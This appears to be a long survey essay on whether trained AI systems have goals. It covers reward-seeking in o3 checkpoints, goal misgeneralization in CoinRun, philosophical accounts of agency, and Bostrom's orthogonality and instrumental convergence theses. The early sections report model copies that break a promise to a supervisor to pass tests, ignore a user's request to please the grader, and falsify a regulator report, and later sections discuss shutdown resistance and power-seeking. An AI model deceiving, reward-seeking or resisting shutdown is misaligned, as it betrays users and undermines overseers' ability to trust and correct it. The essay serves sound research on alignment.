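To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It also worked on three other sets of tasks, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on those tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the team thinks the training only partly overcame this.

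### What happened to o3 during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The team set four authorities against one another: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. Testing each choice with all six pairs of authorities, in both directions, took 36 separately trained copies per checkpoint. Each copy then worked through 14 sets of programming tasks.

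From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the models sided increasingly with the grader against each of the other three authorities. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the shift came simply from later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or recalling them better during longer reasoning, because either should have widened those other gaps too. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short exercises and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less certain on two other sets that the team examined closely.

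Quotation marks matter little, so the team also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and it can finish its work only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

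| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its promise in most cases. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

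This is close to the fair test that the rat experiments suggested for machines. The documents changed what an action would lead to, and the model had never practised the conflict between its grader and its makers. A document, unlike the rats' lever, can hint at the right answer, and the wording could have an unnoticed bias. But the two copies read matched documents with the preferences reversed, which removes much of that risk.

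Some of the written reasoning shows the model comparing outcomes. In one transcript, a late copy of the model recalled that leadership regards any broken promise as a failure. It then predicted that the tests would fail if it kept its word, decided that it wanted to finish the task, promised not to use the tool and used it anyway. The team picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. Still, it fits the most demanding sense of "goal" better than anything known about a walking robot, because the model represents an outcome (a pass from the grader) and uses it to choose what to do.

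Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to game their tests. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model's activations away from its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

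*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning on a language model is not enough by itself to produce it, though the study was a small project for a training course and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

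These results support Turner's claim that reward is not *by definition* a trained system's target. One run produced growing sensitivity to the grader and another apparently did not, so whether a system targets reward depends on its training. The o3 result counts against his prediction that trained systems won't mainly optimize reward, but doesn't refute it. He has said the prediction would be refuted by a system that, after ordinary training, chooses reward without task completion more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tries to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise task, breaking the promise both earned the reward and completed the task, and the model did not tamper with its grader. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

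A closer match is a transcript in which a user asked for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The model pursued reward instead of the task here, but this is one hand-picked case.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

It would help to know which features of a training run lead to reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training set-ups and models. Among other things, the framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as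 seeking reward.

Training on many tasks may favor a habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose a model gets 100,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick specific to that task gets practice from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each task's trick gets practice from only 100. The habit could still get practice from all 100,000, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the rest.

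*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model of the same question, tracks this competition over time. On each attempt, the system either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill. Whichever scores better becomes more common, and both improve with use until they reach a perfect score. Reward-seeking starts out rare but, by assumption, scores somewhat better on average. When there is only one task, the task-specific skill gets nearly all the practice at first, so it may catch up before reward-seeking has spread, and reward-seeking then loses its advantage.

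Reward-seeking on one task makes it more likely on the others, so it spreads faster when there are more tasks. In the model's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to prevail. The relationship is roughly a power law, so multiplying the number of tasks by some fixed factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting share.

The result depends on reward-seeking having that early advantage and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* also treats the two approaches as entirely separate, which it calls unrealistic, since a model that reasons about its grader still has to know how to program.

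Other habits carry over as well as reward-seeking. Arithmetic does, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so does reading the instructions carefully and following them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. This is Turner's point about accompaniments again. In 2022 he considered varied training, and allowed that many different tasks might all reinforce thoughts about reward while only one task reinforced each specific skill. But he added that training would select just as strongly for systems that simply did the tasks.

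With the new models, researchers can study that disagreement by measuring how often a system thinks about reward at the start, how much this helps, and how well it carries over. If a robot has learned to go east instead of to the flag, a common remedy is to move the flag around in training until going east is no longer rewarded. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a model that seeks reward, because a model that correctly works out what its engineers are rewarding will go to the flag wherever they put it.

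No one has shown that variety has this effect on robots. OpenAI's robot hand trained in simulated worlds that varied in their physics but not in their reward, so training never required it to infer what its designers wanted.

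## Whether the rational-agent description fits

In the promise task, a late copy of o3 predicted what would pass its tests and acted on that prediction. This is close to the usual picture of a rational agent, which weighs possible outcomes and takes the action it expects to turn out best. Most of the robots described earlier show no sign of weighing outcomes, yet they walk, fly and handle objects well. Whether they count as rational agents depends on whether the term describes only what a system does or also how it decides.

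### Rational behaviour and rational machinery

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines rationality by behaviour. An agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it. An agent is rational if it always picks the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given what it has observed and any knowledge its designers built in. The designers choose the measure, and the agent doesn't need to contain it.

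One of the book's examples is a vacuum cleaner that cleans two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. This program is rational if the performance measure awards a point for each clean square at each moment. If the measure also deducts a point for every move, the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares.

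Russell and Norvig's types of agent include simple reflex agents, which respond only to the current observation, and reflex agents with an internal state, which keep track of what they can't observe. Goal-based agents choose actions that lead to a goal, and utility-based agents compare how good the results would be. ANYmal's student policy remembers collisions and estimates the ground, so it fits the description of a reflex agent with an internal state. A walking policy can therefore lack a planner and still meet the textbook definition of an agent.

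ANYmal may still fall short of being rational. Walking off a cliff that it can't sense doesn't make it irrational, because under Russell and Norvig's definition, rationality depends on what an agent has observed. But Russell and Norvig also count gathering information as part of rationality, as when a person looks before crossing a road. ANYmal's student policy never learned to tap uncertain ground with a foot, which a rational robot would do if tapping prevented enough falls to justify the delay.

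A stronger claim is that competent agents contain beliefs, goals and a procedure that combines them. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe reinforcement learning in roughly these terms, with a policy that maximizes expected reward "in light of a predictive world model". Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency as requiring action grounded in beliefs and desires, and coherent behaviour that follows from a world model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions as the essential property of an agent.

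The claim that competence requires the machinery described in the definition is false. The cheese-seeking program is competent, though only at a narrow task, and anyone can read it and see that it has no model of the maze. The racing drone's policy is a more impressive counterexample but a less certain one, because nobody has looked for a planner inside its network. Neither example refutes the definition itself, since a policy that doesn't meet it isn't an agent in that sense.

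### The best program for a given machine

Perfect rationality is also too much to ask of a real computer, which may not find the best action before it has to act. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a different standard, called bounded optimality, which applies to the whole program instead of each action:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that machine M can run

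Here V is program l's average score on performance measure U when it runs on machine M in environment E. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs l*.

Suppose a robot has 200 milliseconds to decide where to put its foot. One program responds immediately and is right 90% of the time. Another compares possible steps and is right 99% of the time, but takes 300 milliseconds, by which time the robot has fallen. The first program is better for this robot. On a computer twice as fast, the second would finish in 150 milliseconds and be better.

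The choice of controller also depends on the environment. On a familiar track, the racing drone with a small built-in optimizer flew no faster than the one without, so there is little reason to use the extra computing time. A designer who expects strong gusts should choose the optimizer, because it handled them far better.

Bounded optimality therefore explains why a rational designer might install a controller that doesn't deliberate, but it doesn't show that any trained policy is the best program for its robot. Training finds a program that scores well, not necessarily the best one, and Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines.

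### Brooks and robots without models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a more radical case in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Many robots of the time built a model of their surroundings, used it to make a plan and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought that for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models got in the way, and that it was better "to use the world as its own model", so that a robot could look for a wall again instead of remembering where it was.

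Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple connections between sensors and motors. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No central part held a goal or a plan. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using a network of 57 small state machines.

Trained walkers support Brooks on planning, since they cross difficult ground without any known planner. They are weaker evidence for his view that a robot should sense the world again rather than store a model of it. A blind robot can't look again at the ground, and ANYmal's student policy needed a long memory to climb steps reliably. SWAQ also walked better when it was trained to estimate speed and terrain. These robots seem to benefit from representing the current state of the world, even if they don't represent the results of their actions.

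### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to ascribe goals to a system without looking inside it. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. If this predicts the behaviour well, the ascription is justified, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

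Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this account for a minimal kind of goal. Ascribing to a chess program the goal of capturing the queen can help an opponent predict its moves. Ascribing to a pocket calculator the goal of giving correct answers adds nothing, because the calculator does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A thermostat and a walking robot that recovers from a shove both have goals in this minimal sense.

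It is difficult to tell whether the rational-agent description fits, because any behaviour fits some goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour, and began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In effect, these are the reward functions for which no other action, in any situation, would lead to a higher expected return than the one the policy takes.

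A constant reward always qualifies. If every step of an endless task earns c, every action leads to the same return:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With a constant reward of c = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is 100 whether the robot walks, falls or lies still, so every policy is optimal.

Any policy maximizes some reward, even if constant rewards are ruled out, because an observer can invent a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under such a reward, a robot that trips over its own feet is a perfect optimizer, and so is a stone that lies still. Saying that a system maximizes some reward therefore doesn't help predict what it will do. A useful description has to name a goal that is simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains.

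### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives better outcomes a higher number:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

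The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, d is the action it takes, o is what it observes and n is the number of actions available. E_π is the average over the policy's own behaviour. Each m is a model of something that pursues U with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the model is

m(d | o) = exp(βU(d, o)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, o))

where U(d, o) is the expected utility of action d, the sum covers all the available actions d′, and β sets how reliably the model picks the better action.

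In the team's example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes to it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The model that best predicts the mouse has β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% probability of going to the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

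The same formula can compare two possible goals, getting the cheese and reaching the right-hand square:

| Mouse | MEG for the cheese | MEG for the right-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

MEG avoids the trivial answers in two ways. If U is constant, the most random model gives every action equal probability, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues also let the investigator define goals over the results of actions but not the actions themselves, which excludes the reward for "whatever the policy does". If the goals can also cover actions, every policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score.

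The result therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator thinks to include. It also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse that follows cheese and the mouse that goes right each score 0.69 for both goals. Computing the measure may also be impractical for complex systems, and the team's experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

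For the question about robots, MEG's main shortcoming is that it measures only behaviour. The two toy machines both moved halfway back to their target, one by minimizing a cost and the other by following a stored rule. They get identical scores in the same conditions, although only the first evaluates outcomes.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raise another objection, that such measures confuse trying with skill. Their alternative compares a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

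GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and a model that used all its skill at measuring would reach 17 cm. A model that reaches 16 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice. Models from early 2025 often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger job. This way of scoring goal-directedness relies on testing each ability separately, which would be difficult with a walking policy that can't balance or place a foot except as part of walking.

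Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it is to arise from finding a good policy for a random reward function than from picking a policy at random. In toy worlds with ten states, high-scoring policies tended to keep more states within reach. This measure is also based on the policy's behaviour.

*Discovering Agents* instead identifies agents by intervening, changing one part of a system's world at a time and recording what else responds. An agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. Whether a trained robot passes this test depends on whether the experimenter allows retraining. A walking policy adapts to a reward for walking backwards only if its training algorithm is included in the system being tested.

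### The coin at the end of the level

The mice show how one set of observations can fit two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with trained networks. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The team trained a network with PPO on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested it with the coin in random places.

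The character still ran skilfully to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour and the same reward, so no one could tell from either which goal the network had learned.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested a trained network on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The network got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that ignored the screen and pressed only "right", "right and up" and "right and down" at random got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained character jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

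Langosco and colleagues also tested whether "go right" or "go to the wall" was the better description. They made the end wall passable, and the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic gave its highest estimate of future reward just before the wall. On 950 images from the game, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Although both had learned from the same rewards, the policy behaved as if its goal was to go right, while the critic assigned the most value to being at the wall. Finding the critic's estimate inside a walking policy would therefore not be enough to show what the policy pursues.

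Later work suggests that the network may have learned nothing about the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two assistants to decide when a CoinRun network should hand over to an expert. The assistant given the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The assistant given only the network's second-to-last layer called less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the layer doesn't represent the coin, but their evidence is indirect because they didn't fit a probe for it. Langosco's team also found that both the coin and the end wall affected their critic when they mapped its response to parts of the screen.

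Slightly varying the coin's position during training greatly changes the character's behavior. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the character much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the character to collect them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. A policy that always goes right loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return could produce that policy. Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible.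 The adversary would keep choosing levels with a misplaced coin until the policy went for the coin. They proved that this works with ideal training. In their experiments, current methods based on the idea did better than ordinary training but sometimes failed.

The CoinRun result is usually called "goal misgeneralization", which may suggest more than the experiments establish. Langosco and colleagues define the term with a test of whether behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal or the output of an arbitrary program. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that always walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a single path and got stuck elsewhere. The test separates skilled from broken behaviour, but it would also classify a reliable set of responses that leads to one corner as an agent.

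### Preferences without a list of values

If a system's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them with a score for each option, whether or not the system stores any scores. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 networks that moved through small mazes towards coloured shapes. They trained each network to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to reach another. Afterwards they put each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

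They modelled the choices as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If object A scores 1 more than object B, and B scores 1 more than object C, a network should pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the network would reach more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.7% of those pairs, although nothing in the training had required consistent choices between objects.

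The preferences also reflected each network's history, since features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour. These patterns may not hold for other networks. Colour mattered more in a network that Langosco's team trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

These networks are well described as having preferences, but they may not contain a table of values that they use to choose. A network that steers more strongly towards crosses than rings, and more strongly towards red than black, would make similar choices without such a table.

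### How reward explains a step

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that help clarify what reward explains. Pressing a doorbell is the *triggering cause* of the ring, because it makes the bell ring now. The electrician's work is the *structuring cause*, because it is why pressing the button rings a bell instead of switching on a light.

When ANYmal's foot hits a step, the collision triggers a higher lift. Reward is part of the structuring cause, since it shaped the teacher that the student copied. "It lifts its foot because lifting earned reward" is therefore true of the robot's history, but it doesn't imply that the robot is trying to earn reward now.

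Rewards in training shaped the weights of the network that chose between levers, and each new reward at run time also helped trigger its next choice.

Dretske used learning to explain what makes behaviour an action. Butlin (2022) describes the theory's requirements in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. An internal state must track some feature of the world, and the system must learn to respond to that state partly because it tracks the feature. For example, a bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. Eating them is rewarding, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state.

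ANYmal's student seems to meet Dretske's conditions, because its internal code tracks the ground and training connected that code to its foot movements. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, also seems to meet them, because it learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern that tracks pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet has a function but no goal, and concludes that the conditions are too weak.

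### Does an agent need the right history?

Butlin also requires the learning process to be sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning meets this requirement because it can strengthen an action that earns no reward itself but leads to a situation where reward is available. AlexNet's training does not meet it, since it compares each label the network produces with the correct one, and the label has no effect on which photograph comes next. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning, which supplies the correct output for each input, are not.

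A reward-trained policy remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A network trained by supervised learning to copy that policy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically.

ANYmal's student controller is a hard case for Butlin's account. It learned by imitating a reward-trained teacher, so on this account it should not be an agent, although the teacher, which never left the simulator, was one. The student did control a simulated robot while it learned, so its actions affected its next inputs, but this is not enough for Butlin because the update rule still only compared each output with the teacher's. The case is harder still because some of the student's layers were copied from the teacher. The robot's movements therefore result partly from reward training, the kind of history Butlin requires for agency, and partly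 from imitation.

Butlin explicitly denies that networks that copy a reward-trained policy are agents. He argues that, for them, instrumental value explains only where the training data came from. He could count the whole process, teacher and student together, as sensitive to instrumental value, but the same reasoning would then apply to these copies, because each has a similar process behind it.

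Butlin's best reply is that agency, like biological function, depends on history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. An identical organ that formed by chance would pump just as well without having that function. Similarly, two robots could have the same weights, but only one might act as it does because of what such actions led to in the past. Butlin adds that an account of agency based only on reasoning in the moment would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from a network that plays video games. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

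This is a good defence of history as part of the explanation of a robot's behaviour. History is less useful for predicting what the robot will do, because two robots with identical weights will respond identically to any test. It can still provide clues when nobody knows what the weights compute. For example, an engineer who knows that a student copied a sighted teacher has reason to doubt that the student will search for information. Butlin also says that his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour in animals, so it doesn't compete with the devaluation test.

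The two ideas can give opposite answers:

| System | Agent by Butlin's 2022 account? | Compares outcomes at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| SWAQ, the reward-trained walker | Yes | No evidence that it does |
| ANYmal's student | No, or only in part | No evidence that it does |
| Racing drone with a trained policy | Yes | Probably not |
| Racing drone with hand-built predictive control | No | Yes |
| VIP-Loco with its planner | Yes | Yes |

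The drone with predictive control compares possible flights many times a second, but it doesn't meet Butlin's requirement of learning as well as planning, because engineers supplied both its model and its cost function. The racing policy seems only to store good responses, but it counts as an agent because it learned them through reward training.

VIP-Loco has a learned model and a planner. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model to search ahead are capable of what can reasonably be called acting for reasons. When VIP-Loco takes a step because its model predicts a high return, the prediction counts in favour of the step and helps cause it.

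Dung objects that this is only goal-directed control. A person who acts for a reason usually has beliefs that can combine with many different desires, and can reflect on the reason and reject it. Dung suggests that these abilities together are sufficient for intentional action, but leaves open whether they are necessary. VIP-Loco's planner can reject a step that scores badly, but it can't assess the score itself. The o3 transcript comes closer to this kind of reflection, because the model recalled a reason to keep its promise before deciding to break it. However, a single hand-picked transcript can't show that the decision depended on that reflection.

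## What follows for the orthogonality thesis and the fear of optimizers

VIP-Loco's planner ranks possible steps by a score, which its engineers could change without changing the ranking procedure. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that skill and aims can vary independently like this in minds of almost any kind. By a final goal he means something that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

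The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. He also allows exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a version closer to engineering, which is that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

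Fears about AI usually combine this thesis with two further claims:

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence | A reason why intelligent agents could not have certain goals |
| Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive and gain resources | A wide range of goals that give no such reasons |
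| A prediction about training | Training will produce capable systems with goals that nobody intended | Capable trained systems with no goals, or only the intended ones |

Experiments on trained robots bear mainly on the prediction about training.

### One algorithm, many rewards

The REINFORCE update uses the size of the return, whatever the engineers chose to reward. PPO trained both SWAQ and the CoinRun network. Song and colleagues also used the same training method for two drone policies, one that followed a flight plan and one that took its own route through the gates.

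So something like orthogonality holds for training processes, because the algorithm doesn't restrict what its users can reward. But users can't expect equal skill from every reward. If a robot earns reward only for opening a door, it learns nothing from REINFORCE until it happens to open one. The drone policy rewarded for following a plan was also much less robust than the one rewarded for progress.

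This is also a fact about the algorithm, not the controllers it produces. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that have both a level of intelligence and a final goal, but a policy trained by PPO might have no goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis is unrealistic in separating intelligence from values. It holds that evolved intelligence has values built in, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Walking policies are similar in one respect, since the reward determines which movements they practise and which facts are worth remembering. That is a good reason not to think of a trained policy as a general-purpose skill with a goal added. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because the way evolution produced intelligent animals doesn't show that other kinds of intelligence are impossible. He expected evolved creatures,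 even aliens, to care about things like food and injury, but thought a machine need not.

### A walker has no goal to exchange

A conventional chess program and a drone that uses predictive control both store their goal separately from their method of pursuing it. A programmer can make the chess program try to lose by reversing its position scores, without changing the code that generates and compares moves. Engineers can make a similar change to the drone's cost function.

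Nobody has found a separate goal of this kind in an ordinary walking policy. An operator can change SWAQ's commanded velocity, but to make the robot crawl, engineers would have to retrain the policy, which would change its skills along with its aim. Intelligence and goals therefore aren't independent of each other inside this policy. BFM-Zero, the humanoid controller that accepts interchangeable rewards, comes closer to separating them, although the reward itself stays in the operator's software.

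None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis. One system that mixes skill and aim doesn't show that every system must, and the drone with predictive control separates them at a modest level of intelligence. Bostrom also wrote that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes. A stimulus-response controller has no such motivations, so it falls outside the thesis. It would also rank very low on his scale of intelligence, even if it walks well, because it does no planning or means-ends reasoning.

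### Staying upright and staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the more alarming of Bostrom's two theses. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom argues that most goals also give an agent reasons to keep its goal unchanged, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

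This argument applies only to a system that represents an outcome, can tell how a shutdown would affect that outcome, and chooses its actions accordingly. SWAQ cannot tell from its inputs that a person is reaching for the off switch. It keeps the robot from falling after a stumble, but that is no reason to expect the robot to guard its battery or resist being switched off.

Training could still produce self-protective behaviour without any such reasoning. SWAQ's reward function included a large penalty for episodes that ended early, which taught the policy to avoid falls. If the simulator had also contained people who sometimes ended episodes by pressing an off switch, the same penalty might have taught the policy to back away from an outstretched hand without any plan to survive. To rule out self-protective behaviour, an engineer needs to check both what the training rewarded and whether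 the policy plans.

Comparing outcomes also doesn't automatically lead to self-preservation. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues, against Omohundro, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so its search never reaches a plan for protecting the power supply, however fast the computer is. This objection applies to the Sokoban network, whose known plans consist of steps and pushes on a board, and to VIP-Loco, whose internal model predicts its body's movements and its reward. It doesn't rule out self-preservation in a system whose model of the world includes its own shutdown, as a language model's could.

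Even when an agent does have goals, power may be useful to it without the agent seizing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, while the fear that AI will disempower humanity needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
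- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. In his view, the leading arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish the catastrophic claim. He notes that many of them depend on the assumption that artificial agents have goals and optimize them.

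Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states that assumption openly. His agent always maximizes expected utility, and he represents ignorance about its goals by choosing its utility function at random. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose later between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second path is better two times out of three. Keeping options open is therefore useful for most goals.

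If one path leads to a choice between A and B and the other to a choice between C and D, neither gives more power, and an observer needs to know the agent's goals to predict which path it will take. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may often be of little use for prediction. He thinks it is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

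A stimulus-response walker doesn't satisfy this argument's starting assumption. The path it takes depends on its training, and we can't predict that path from the two-in-three calculation.

### When stored responses are not enough

Walking is a narrow skill, so someone worried about much more capable systems can fairly object that we learn little about them from a walking controller. The controller faces the same problem over and over and can correct most mistakes within a second. A system that could run a laboratory would face new problems and have to carry out long chains of steps. If that requires models and planning, training for it might produce the sort of agent that Bostrom and Omohundro describe.

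Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when this would happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a system that a designer has optimized from a system that is itself an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimizer*, the term Taufeeque and colleagues later applied to the Sokoban network.

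They expect varied tasks to favour mesa-optimizers. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can put in a total effort P, and the trained system can put in its own effort x each time it meets a situation. Producing a system capable of that much searching uses up f(x) of the training effort, and the rest goes into tuning responses for the N situations. The total effort that benefits each situation is then

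(P − f(x)) / N + x

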